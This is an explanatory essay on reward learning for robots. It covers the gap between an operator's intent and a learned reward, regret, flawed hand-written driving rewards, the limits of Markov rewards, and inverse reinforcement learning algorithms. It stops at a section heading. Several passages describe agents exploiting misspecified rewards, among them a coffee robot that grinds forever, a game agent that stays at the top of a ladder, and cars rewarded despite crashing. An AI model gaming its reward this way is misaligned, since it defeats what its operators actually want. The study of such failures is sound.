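# Learned rewards and human intention: whether robots can be given the goals their operators want

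## What it means for a robot's goal to match its operator's intention

People usually set a robot's goal by writing it down, either as a target position or as a formula that scores the robot's behaviour. Reward learning is a family of methods in which the robot instead infers its goal by observing a person who performs the task, corrects the robot's attempts or picks the better of two attempts. The robot works out a scoring formula, called a reward function, that would explain what the person did, and then acts to score as highly as it can. How well the method works depends on how closely the reward function matches what the person had in mind.

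The match between a robot's goal and its operator's intention matters more as the robot works with less supervision. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous robot as one that can sense its surroundings and pursue its objectives on its own. A welding arm in a factory needs little autonomy, because engineers arrange the workplace so that nothing unexpected happens. A robot in a kitchen will meet situations that nobody planned for, and what it does then depends on its objectives. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (Karnan, 2024) uses the term value misalignment for learned behaviour that departs from people's intentions and preferences.

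The operator is the person whose intention the robot should serve, and the demonstrator is the person who shows the robot what to do. They are often the same person, but a nurse might teach a robot that will work for a patient.

### A robot arm and a cup of coffee

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup of coffee from one end of a table to the other. A laptop lies in the middle, and a person sits along one side. The operator wants the arm to keep the cup upright, stay low so that a dropped cup falls only a short way, and keep well away from the laptop and the person.

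Roboticists have used versions of this scene for about a decade. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017), participants pushed on a moving robot arm to make it straighten a cup, travel lower or avoid a laptop, with one wish per task. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) combines all four wishes in a single simulated scene.

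The terms for describing the scene come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by maximising a score. A state is a snapshot of everything that could matter at one moment. For a similar mug-carrying task, *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes the state with 19 numbers, which cover the position and rotation of the robot's hand, the objects in the scene and the person. An action is what the robot does next, such as the torque it applies at its joints. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run, from when the arm sets off until it stops. Researchers often record only the states, and Merker and colleagues use 21 snapshots for each run. A policy is a rule that gives the robot an action for every state it might be in.

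A feature is a measurable aspect of a state. Merker and colleagues measure four for the coffee task: the horizontal distance from the robot's hand to the laptop, the horizontal distance to the person, the height above the table, and how closely the cup's axis points straight up. A reward function turns these measurements into one number by weighting each of them and adding up:

R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + θ₃φ₃(s) + θ₄φ₄(s), or R = θ·φ for short.

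Here s is a state, each φ is a feature and each θ is its weight. The weights represent the operator's priorities. A positive weight on distance from the person means that extra distance raises the score, a negative weight on height means that extra height lowers it, and a weight of zero means that the feature has no effect. Hwang and colleagues use five features and let each weight be only +1, −1 or 0, but even this coarse scheme gives 242 different preferences (3⁵, less the case where every weight is 0).

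The return of a trajectory ξ is the sum of the rewards along it. Because the weights θ stay fixed during the run, one can total each feature first and then apply the weights. The return is therefore θ·Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) is the vector of feature totals. Some formulations also discount later rewards, which makes little difference on a short trip across a table.

A weighted sum is a simplification that can miss part of what people want. In the survey responses in *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), one person wanted a knife kept further away than a fork, but added that "past a certain distance it doesn't matter how far they are." A plain weight on distance has no such limit, so the robot gains by moving away from the person for as long as it has room. Other respondents' preferences about one feature depended on another. Six wanted more distance from the person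 for sharper utensils, and seven wanted the robot's hand further from a hotter stove. The operator of the coffee robot may likewise care much less about distance when the cup is empty.

Better features can fix this. For example, one feature could count distance only up to one metre, and another could multiply distance by the temperature of the coffee. But someone has to think of these features, and no choice of weights can represent a preference about something the robot does not measure. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) consider it unrealistic to specify in advance every feature that may matter to a person.

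### Instruction, intention, goal state and reward

"Telling a robot what to do" covers several things that can differ from one another. One is the instruction, meaning the words the operator uses. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a user who says only "Stay away" to a robot with a mug. The words apply equally well to the laptop, the table and the person, so a robot could follow them to the letter and still avoid the wrong one.

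A goal state is a condition that should hold when the robot has finished, such as the cup standing at the far end of the table. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) uses goal states as objectives, partly because people find them easier to state than reward functions. In its example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The easiest plan uses the nearest tea leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of a cupboard. The robot reaches the goal state it was given, but the user, who had good tea in mind, is disappointed. The user can add a plan to fetch the ladder, climb it and take the good leaves from the top. But the user does not know that this robot cannot climb ladders, and does not care whether it uses one. The plan is therefore only evidence of what the user intends.

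A reward function scores how the robot reaches a final state as well as the state itself. Many routes bring the cup to the far end of the table, and the reward function ranks them and determines how much extra tilt is worth accepting for another ten centimetres of distance from the laptop. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that planners can include conditions on the route in the description of the final state, so goal descriptions and reward functions overlap more than they seem to. Reward functions are more convenient for expressing trade-offs.

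The intention is what the operator wants to happen, spoken or not. Much of it stays unspoken because no alternative occurs to anyone. As Mechergui and Sreedharan remark, nobody who asks for tea would think to specify that it needs water. The true reward is the reward function that would score behaviour as the operator does. Researchers generally assume from the start that such a function exists. Bajcsy and colleagues posit an objective that the person knows and the robot does not; Bobu and colleagues do the same, but treat the person's knowledge as implicit. The assumption is a reasonable idealisation for carrying a coffee cup, but it is less safe if the operator has never considered whether a near miss with the laptop is worse than a few spilled drops, and so has an intention but no definite weighting of the two.

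### Misalignment as regret

Mechergui and Sreedharan define misalignment as a yes-or-no property. A stated goal is misaligned with the real one if at least one sequence of actions, starting from the robot's actual situation, achieves the stated goal but not the real one. By this test, "cup at the far end of the table" is misaligned, because the arm could move the cup there by way of the person's lap. The goal is misaligned even if the robot happens to choose a route that achieves the real one.

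With a reward function one can ask instead how much the operator loses by what the robot actually does. This quantity is the regret. Write θ* for the operator's true weights and θ̂ for the weights that the robot has learned. The robot takes the trajectory ξ̂ that has the highest return under θ̂. Then

regret = (highest value of θ*·Φ(ξ) over all trajectories ξ) − θ*·Φ(ξ̂).

Both terms use the operator's weights. The first is the best return the operator could have had, and the second is the return the operator gets. When chance affects the outcome, both are average returns.

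In an invented example, the arm has three possible routes, each ten time steps long. Every feature scores between 0 and 1 at each step, so its total over a route is between 0 and 10. The operator's weights are 4 for an upright cup, −1 for height, 2 for distance from the laptop and 3 for distance from the person. The robot has learned the first three weights exactly but doesn't take the person into account at all, so its fourth weight is 0.

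| Route | Upright | Height | Distance from laptop | Distance from person | Return under the operator's weights | Return under the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the laptop | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 53 | 38 |
| Around it, on the person's side | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 60 | 54 |
| Around it, on the far side | 9 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 72 | 45 |

The robot goes round on the person's side because 54 is the highest number in its column. The operator values that route at 60 and the far side at 72, so the regret is 12.

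The size of the error in the weights is a poor guide to the regret. Suppose the robot had set the weight for the person at 1.5, half its true value. The far side would then score 58.5 against 57 for the person's side, and the robot would take the operator's favourite route with no regret. At a weight of 1, the scores would be 54 and 56, so the robot would take the person's side and the operator would lose the full 12 points.

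Whether the flaw in the learned weights does harm also depends on the surroundings. If the person gets up and leaves, the route the robot ranks highest is again the one the operator prefers, and the flaw is harmless until somebody sits down.

A better planner can make things worse. A weaker planner that never found the route on the person's side would compare 38 with 45 and take the far side, as the operator wanted. A better planner finds the route on the person's side, which scores 54, and takes it. More generally, according to a summary of value alignment research published by the Future of Life Institute, improving a system's decision-making may lead to worse outcomes when its objective is misaligned.

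Researchers have long judged robots by the operator's own reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm performs close to the expert it learns from, as scored by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. This is possible because the return is a weighted sum of feature totals, so a robot whose totals match the expert's earns the same return whatever the weights are. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count failures rather than adding up losses. Their agent acts for a person through a series of tasks and tries to limit the number in which it surprises the person by doing worse than the person would have done.

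One weakness of regret as a measure is that its units are arbitrary. If all the operator's weights are multiplied by ten, the regret becomes 120, even though the routes are the same. Researchers therefore rescale it. Merker and colleagues average the true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the robot ranks highest, then normalise the result by the range of true rewards in the whole test set. On a scale where the worst of the three coffee routes is 0 and the best is 1, the robot's choice scores about 0.37.

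The other weakness is more fundamental, because nobody can observe θ* directly. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledged that each participant might have a different objective in mind, which the researchers could not access directly. So they chose the true objective themselves and showed participants the behaviour it called for. Merker and colleagues told their 12 participants the four objectives of the coffee task. Such experiments measure whether a robot can recover an objective that a researcher gave a person. That is probably easier than recovering a person's own objective, since the participants start with a clear list of what matters and the robot's features match that list.

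### The argument for learning rewards

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the field's founding problem, which is to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given a record of its behaviour over time, a record of its sensory inputs, and a model of its physical surroundings. The problem is called inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They found that this set is large, a difficulty that has occupied the field ever since, and derived three algorithms for choosing among its members. They wanted to help machines acquire skills from a skilled performer and to find out what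 a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

A robot could copy a person's behaviour instead of learning a reward function. Bobu and colleagues compare the two approaches. Imitation needs no human model, meaning an account of how people's behaviour depends on what they want, but the robot also copies the person's mistakes and copes badly when conditions change. If someone moves the laptop half a metre, the copied path may lead straight over it. A robot that has learned to value distance from the laptop can plan a new path. Russell also argued that a reward function is more transferable than copied behaviour. But Bobu and colleagues note that reward learning requires a lot of data and an assumed human model.

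Set out as an argument, the case for learned rewards has four premises.

1. Objectives that people write by hand leave out things they care about.
2. What people do, and how they judge what a robot does, carries information about what they want.
3. A robot can infer a reward function from that information.
4. A robot that maximises the inferred reward function does what its operator wants.

The failings of hand-written objectives are a reason to look for an alternative, but they do not show that learning will do better. In simple cases, behaviour clearly carries information about what a person wants. Someone who pushes a robot's arm down towards the table presumably wants it lower. Bajcsy and colleagues built their method on this observation, at a time when controllers commonly treated such a push as a disturbance and returned to the planned path. But the same push could come from a person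 who wants the cup lower, from one who wants it slower and pushes clumsily, or from one who has bumped into the arm. The robot chooses between these readings using its model of the human, so the reward it infers depends on that model, and any errors in the model carry over to the reward.

The step from an inferred reward to the wanted behaviour is the easiest to take for granted. In the coffee example, the learned weights are right for three of the four features. They also rank two of the three pairs of routes as the operator would, placing both detours above the path over the laptop. The robot would therefore score fairly well on a test that measured only how often it agrees with the operator. But the weights rank the two detours in the wrong order, and that order determines whether the robot carries the coffee past the person's elbow.

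## Turning what an operator wants into a reward function

Part of the case for learning rewards is that people write poor reward functions. Researchers have tested this claim on experts and, more recently, on lay people. Some of the problems would also affect learned rewards, because they come from the operator's beliefs about the robot or from the limits of reward functions themselves.

### Rewards written by experts

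Self-driving cars make a good test case because many research groups have written reward functions for the same task and people broadly agree on what bad driving is. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications and were able to calculate how the reward function scores particular trips for nine of them. Seven of those nine reward functions give a higher score to a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes than to one that stays parked.

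Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre and loses 40 for a collision. On a 10-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 40 = 10 points, while a parked car scores zero. If the designer raises the penalty to 60, the crash scores −10 and the parked car ranks higher, as it should. But the penalty is still too low to rule out reckless driving. A completed trip earns 100 points, so a car that crashes halfway through ten trips and completes the eleventh, averaging one crash every six kilometres, scores the same as a car that never leaves the garage.

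Knox and colleagues looked at this break-even point for nine reward functions. Even under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as they would expect of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American before reaching it. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety doesn't matter. A low crash penalty also has a practical purpose, because under a high one, a car that crashes constantly early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

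Eight research groups explained how they had arrived at their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a formula, trained a car, watched it drive and adjusted the weights until it drove acceptably. At least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded driving habits, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, as well as results. These habits are usually good, but a car that loses points for changing lanes is discouraged from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that researchers on autonomous driving gave reward design too little attention.

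Driving involves so many considerations that these failures might be due to the task more than the people. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) therefore gave a much simpler problem to 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct answer is 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise.

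Even so, 53% submitted a reward function that failed in at least one layout of the grid, meaning an agent maximising it would not do the task properly. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submissions worked, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners.

The interviews point to a cause. Most participants (83%) rated how good each condition was in itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The ranking seems reasonable, but the agent adds up its rewards over time, and a hungry agent beside the water can collect 0.3 at every step with little risk of losing it. Its best policy is to stand there drinking indefinitely.

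Trial and error did not solve the participants' problems, and it created a new one. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had discarded an earlier version that did much better with at least one standard learning algorithm. In separate computer experiments, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them performed. Changing a single setting of the learning algorithm, such as how heavily it discounts later rewards, produced an almost unrelated ranking. So a designer who tunes a reward until the robot behaves well learns how that reward works with that algorithm, but perhaps little about the reward alone. However, the study covered only one small task, and each session lasted an hour.

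Booth and colleagues take their results as support for the approach in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, written with particular training situations in mind. The robot infers the objective from this evidence, which makes written rewards similar to learned ones, and plans cautiously in situations the designer may not have considered, such as a new type of terrain. On this view, a reward function that works only when food and water are close together is still useful evidence, provided the robot's inference accounts for which layouts the designer had in mind.

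### Lay people, goals and rewards

If trained people struggle with four numbers, lay people would probably do worse, and would probably do better with goals than with rewards. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested whether lay people do better with goals, using 15 participants recruited online. Each participant watched videos of three tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they wrote an objective that would produce the same behaviour, once as a goal and once as a reward. To write a goal, they selected which facts from a list should be true at the end. To write a reward, they filled in a table of points for taking a given action while a given fact was true.

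Participants gave correct goals 17.8% of the time and correct rewards 46.7% of the time. The most common mistake with goals was to include a condition that was true only during the task, not at the end. For example, a participant would list "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot puts the suitcase down before the end, so no final state could satisfy the goal. A table of points is better suited to intermediate steps, because the robot can collect points for holding the suitcase and then put it down.

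Much of the gap is due to the study's design. When Rani and colleagues added animations that showed facts becoming false, correct goals rose to 73.3% and correct rewards to 66.7%. Only five people took part in that round, so these figures represent 11 and 10 correct answers out of 15. In another variant, 15 new participants awarded points for facts without reference to actions, and both methods scored 66.7%. The main study also scored rewards more leniently. It counted a reward as correct even if it allowed behaviours other than the one in the video, but counted a goal as wrong if it left something out. Without those lenient passes, correct rewards fall from 46.7% to 37.8%, still about double the figure for goals.

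However, 86.7% of participants in the main study found goals easier to specify than rewards. Participants took an average of 82 seconds to specify a goal and 149 to specify a reward, and they reported a heavier workload for rewards. A separate group of 15 people picked which of three videos matched a given objective, and did about equally well with goals (93.3%) and rewards (91.1%).

These results undercut the assumption, which Mechergui and Sreedharan share, that people specify goals more successfully than rewards. But they do not show that lay people can write rewards as well as experts. A reward passed if it reproduced one video in one setting, whereas Booth and colleagues required rewards to work in every layout. The tasks involved six or seven facts, four or five actions and no randomness. More importantly, participants did not have to work out what they wanted, because the video showed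 them the behaviour to aim for. An operator at home has no such video and has to decide what counts as good behaviour as well as how to encode it.

One remedy is to check a written reward against the operator's own judgements. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric of how well a person's preferences between behaviours agree with the ranking a reward function produces. According to the paper, the result may mislead if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person believes. A further difficulty is that those beliefs may be false.

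### The operator's beliefs about the robot

The yes-or-no test of misalignment that Mechergui and Sreedharan propose in *Goal Alignment* has an exact form. A state is the set of facts that are true in it, and a goal is the set of facts that must be true at the end. Write G^H for the stated goal and G\* for the real one. The robot starts in state I^R, and a model D^R describes what its actions do. Let T(π, I^R, D^R) be the state it reaches by carrying out a sequence of actions π. The stated goal is misaligned if some π exists for which

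T(π, I^R, D^R) ⊇ G^H but T(π, I^R, D^R) ⊉ G\*.

This test depends entirely on the real robot and its real surroundings, but the user chose G^H using a different model, D^H, which contains their own beliefs about what the robot can do. An operator who thinks the coffee arm cannot reach across the person's lap sees no need to forbid it, so the goal "cup at the far end" may be adequate within D^H. Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore expect little from asking users whether they have left anything out. The question might help people who have forgotten something, but these users have already described everything that matters in the situation they imagine.

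If a user supplies a plan, the robot can simulate it in the user's model to work out the final state the user expects. The real goal must be some part of that state, so the robot can ask about individual facts in it, such as the quality of the tea leaves or the position of the ladder.

The same problem is worse with rewards. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a robot that can press one of two buttons. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the robot can do nothing after pressing either. Suppose the operator believes the left button is safe, but the safe button is actually the one on the right. Rewards in this example are assigned to actions, so all that matters is which button earns more.

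| Button with the higher reward | What the operator expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Safe end state | Unsafe end state |
| Right | Unsafe end state | Safe end state |
| Neither (equal rewards) | Could be either | Could be either |

The operator will accept a reward function only if every policy they think it might produce leads to safety. Only the reward in the top row passes this test, but in reality it leads the robot to the unsafe state. The reward in the middle row would work in reality, but the operator would reject it as a mistake. No reward function meets the operator's expectations in both their own model and the real one. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense here to speak of the operator's true reward function, and that methods such as inverse reward design, which look for a single reward to fit both the imagined and the actual environment, can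 fail because no such reward exists.

The conclusion depends on attaching rewards to button presses. If the operator could reward the outcome directly, with one point for ending up safe, the same reward would be right however the buttons were wired. The example therefore supports asking people about outcomes more strongly than it supports the claim that true rewards don't exist. Rewarding outcomes doesn't solve the problem entirely, because an operator may give no score to a state they believe the robot cannot reach, such as standing on the table.

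Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the robot infer what the operator expected when writing a reward. It works out which policies would be best in the operator's model of the environment. States that none of those policies visit may be ones to avoid, and states that all of them visit may be ones to reach. The robot then looks for a plan that meets these expectations in the real environment, and asks the operator about particular states if it cannot find one. In simulated grid worlds of up to 144 squares, the robot asked about 1 to 14 questions on average, and its final plans broke none of the expectations. Plans from a simplified version of inverse reward design broke roughly one to six expectations. The robot had a large advantage in these tests because it knew the operator's mistaken model exactly and received only truthful answers.

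### Treating means as ends

Operators also have beliefs about how to get what they want, and these can end up in the reward function as though they were goals. The driving rewards for staying in lane are an example. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that rewarding intermediate steps in this way can lead to the worst behaviour available, even when the steps themselves are sensible.

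Their example has three states, which one can picture as a coffee robot's working day. The robot spends most of its time waiting for an order, with a reward of 0 per step. At each waiting step, an order arrives with a small probability ε. The robot then grinds the beans, which is noisy and has a reward of −1. It can stay at the grinder indefinitely, or serve the coffee for a large reward M and go back to waiting.

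Suppose M = 100 and ε = 0.01. A full cycle lasts 102 steps on average (100 of waiting, one of grinding and one of serving) and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best any policy can do. Now suppose the reward function is correct except for grinding, which it scores at 5 instead of −1 because the operator is always pleased to hear the grinder start. Serving coffee as before earns 105 per cycle, or about 1.03 per step, while grinding without a pause earns 5 per step. A robot that maximises this reward therefore grinds for ever, and by the operator's real standard it earns −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

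The damage occurs because the robot can reach the valuable state only rarely and can stay as long as it likes in a worthless state that leads there. Marklund and colleagues prove that under these conditions, even a slight blending of the two kinds of value is enough to cause the damage, provided M is large and ε is small.

Learning the reward from people does not remove the problem, and may introduce it. People comparing two short pieces of behaviour tend to favour the one that leaves the robot better placed for what comes next, but a common learning method assumes that they judge only what happens within each piece. Marklund and colleagues show that if people count future prospects in full, and the robot learns from unlimited comparisons between single steps, the learned reward matches the long-run value of each state rather than its immediate reward. The coffee robot again stays at the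 grinder under that reward.

Something similar has happened in practice. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely because the learned reward was high there. Their result about learned rewards matching long-run value does not depend on the three-state example, but they prove that the worst behaviour follows only in that example. They also define blending by an exact formula that they do not expect real learned rewards to fit, so it is still unknown how often robots are at risk.

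### What a reward function can express

Even if the operator has no false beliefs and never confuses means with ends, there may be no reward function that captures the task. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Most reinforcement learning uses these rewards, but they cannot express a task that requires an agent to take each of two actions in exactly one of two states.

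A household robot goes back and forth between a kitchen and a living room, and can take either the corridor or the terrace each way. The operator wants it to return by a different route from the one it took out, perhaps to spread the wear on the floors, but does not mind which route comes first. The state is the room the robot is in. Two policies are acceptable: corridor out and terrace back, or the reverse.

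"Corridor out, terrace back" beats "terrace out, terrace back" only if the corridor earns more than the terrace on the way out, since the return trips are identical. "Terrace out, corridor back" beats "corridor out, corridor back" only if the terrace earns more on the way out. These conditions contradict each other, so no choice of rewards makes the two acceptable policies better than the two unacceptable ones.

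Tasks that no Markov reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and defined each task as a list of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could express some of these tasks but not all. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. They prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. This is a problem for a designer who does not know where the robot will be used.

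The standard reply is that the state left out necessary information. If it also records which route the robot took out, the operator can solve the problem by giving one point for coming back the other way. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that Abel and his collaborators later resolved one of their own counterexamples by constructing the state differently. The reply works in principle against examples of this kind, but in practice somebody has to know what the robot should remember, which is similar to the problem of choosing features. Recording everything is rarely possible, because a robot with two options at each of 20 steps already has over a million possible histories, and it would have to learn what each is worth.

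A longer memory does not help if the operator cannot rank the outcomes. A reward function assigns every trajectory a number, so it always ranks one of any two trajectories higher or ranks them exactly equal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who thinks rewards can represent all goals must therefore rule out goals that people cannot compare or measure on a common scale.

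### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) extend this point into a broader objection, arguing that human preferences have gaps. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom may prefer neither, yet not think the two equally good. If the two were tied, a small improvement to one would settle the choice, but here it may not. A reward function fills such gaps with a definite exchange rate that the person never had.

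They also argue that preferences are the wrong thing to learn even where they are complete, because people construct them from reasons and values. An operator who prefers the coffee arm to keep its distance may be afraid of burns or may dislike having machines nearby. Both reasons lead to the same choices while the coffee is hot. If the coffee is iced, only the dislike of machines is still a reason for distance, and the operator's past preferences don't show which reason applies. Because preferences also change over time and between contexts, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have AI systems follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected have agreed on, instead of matching any one person's preferences.

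Some defenders of rewards deny that there is a worrying gap between what an operator wants and what a reward function can express. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton hold that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes this. The argument by Silver and his colleagues covers people who already have weights for their objectives, but it doesn't help with people who have none.

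A better answer is that the philosophical point is right but has limited reach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against one another. Carrying a cup across a table is such a task. Few operators would insist that ten centimetres of distance from a laptop can't be compared with a few degrees of tilt, and an approximate weighting does little harm if the resulting route is acceptable. They also concede that any representation of preferences has to balance expressiveness against ease of use. A complete list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and offer almost no guidance in a new situation, whereas a reward function is compact and scores situations that nobody has compared. The alternatives they discuss include rewards with several separate components, which can show where a choice is hard, but a robot that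 uses one must still pick a route or stop and ask.

This answer becomes weaker as the robot's job grows. A care robot might have to decide whether to let an unsteady patient walk to the kitchen alone. The patient may have no settled view of how much safety they would give up for independence. A robot that learns a reward from the patient's past choices will still put a number on that tradeoff, and nothing in the reward function will indicate whether the number reflects a view the patient actually holds.

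## How a robot infers a reward from human behaviour

To quantify a tradeoff like the patient's, a robot needs three inputs. The first is a record of what a person did. The second is a set of candidate reward functions, usually all the ways of weighting a fixed list of features. The third is a human model, which gives the probability that a person with a given reward function would act in a given way. The robot favours the candidates that make the person's actual behaviour most probable, and produces either a single reward function or a probability for each candidate.

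### A choice between two routes

Suppose the operator of the coffee robot guides its arm across the table by hand and can take either of two routes. Route A is 4 units long and passes the laptop, while Route B is 6 units long and avoids it. The robot has been given the operator's penalty for length, which is 1 point per unit. It has not been given the penalty for passing the laptop, which is either 0 or 5 points, and it starts by treating the two values as equally likely.

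Most methods assume that people usually choose what they want but sometimes slip. In the standard version the person is Boltzmann-rational, which means that the probability of choosing an option c rises exponentially with its return r(c):

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

The sum runs over the choice set, which contains every option c′ that the person could have taken. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always take the best option. With β = 1, the human model makes these predictions:

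| Cost of passing the laptop | Return of A | Return of B | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −6 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 5 | −9 | −6 | 0.047 | 0.953 |

Now the operator takes route B. Following Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies its starting belief in each cost by the probability of route B under that cost, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The starting beliefs are equal, so they cancel out:

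belief that the operator cares about the laptop = 0.953 / (0.953 + 0.119) ≈ 0.89

If the operator had taken route A instead, the belief would have fallen to 0.047 / (0.047 + 0.881) ≈ 0.05.

A trip by route A is stronger evidence than a trip by route B, because an operator who cares about the laptop takes route A past it only 5% of the time, while one who doesn't care takes the longer route B 12% of the time. If the robot sees one trip by each route, its estimate of the probability that the operator cares therefore drops to 0.30 instead of returning to 0.5. Two trips by route B would raise it to 0.98.

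The robot's belief depends on the value of β as much as on the trips. A robot that assumed β = 0.1 would treat the operator's choice of B as mostly noise, and its belief would rise only to 0.56. If it assumed β = 5, its belief would exceed 0.999. The operator's choice is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the robot's model of the human.

### Matching an expert's features

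The earliest algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumed a flawless demonstrator, equivalent to an infinite β. If a flawless operator takes route B, the robot can conclude only that passing the laptop costs at least 2, because any higher cost also makes B the better route. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell chose from such ranges by preferring the reward function that gives the observed policy the largest advantage over worse ones. By itself, this rule would set the laptop cost as high as the robot's limits allow, although nothing the operator did suggests so high a cost.

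The algorithm by Abbeel and Ng avoids having to pick one reward by searching for behaviour with the same average feature totals as the expert's:

1. Start with any policy and measure its average feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the collection.
4. Repeat until the margin falls below a small threshold ε.

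When the loop stops, at least one policy in the collection scores within ε of the expert, whatever the expert's true weights are, provided the weights are scaled to a fixed maximum size. A person can look through the policies and pick one, or the robot can draw one at random before each run, with the odds set so that its average feature totals come close to the expert's.

Abbeel and Ng tried this in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm produced a recognisable imitation of all five. It gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for careful driving and +0.234 for hitting as many cars as possible, so the method learns bad goals as readily as good ones. These weights make sense, but the theory guarantees only the performance of the resulting policies, and the researchers chose the final policies by inspection.

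### Demonstrators who vary

Real demonstrators don't do the same thing every time. Suppose the operator takes route B on three trips out of four. A robot can match this by taking B three times out of four, but with hundreds of possible routes, many mixtures would produce the same feature totals. Some of those mixtures favour particular routes without any basis in the features.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the mixture that matches the demonstrated feature totals and is otherwise as evenly spread as possible. Entropy is a measure of this spread. The solution has a simple form, in which the probability of a trajectory ξ depends only on its return:

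P(ξ | θ) = exp(θ·Φ(ξ)) / Z(θ)

As before, θ holds the weights and Φ(ξ) the feature totals. Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·Φ(ξ)) over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with every possible trajectory in the choice set. It omits β because β only multiplies the weights, so a more reliable demonstrator can't be distinguished from one with stronger preferences.

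To find the weights, the robot starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction given by the demonstrator's average feature totals minus the totals that the current weights predict. In the two-route example, with a laptop penalty of 0, the robot predicts that the operator will pass the laptop on 88% of trips. The operator actually passes it on 25%, so the robot raises the penalty. With a penalty of 5, it predicts only 5%, so it lowers the penalty. It settles on a penalty of about 3.1, where it predicts 25%.

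Most of the computation goes into the predictions, because the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm avoids listing them. It works backwards from the end of the task to find how likely each action is in each state, then forwards from the start to find how often the person is expected to visit each state. The calculation is exact if the outcome of every action is certain. If outcomes are partly random, it is an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on what people do.

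Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose trips over 12 weeks covered more than 100,000 miles. The model described each route with 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns. It was then given the start and destination of 7,403 trips it had not seen. On average, its predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72% for the fastest route. The model got at least 90% of the distance right on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest route. These are useful gains over a simple rule, but a model can predict which routes drivers take without capturing why they take them.

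### Keeping more than one answer

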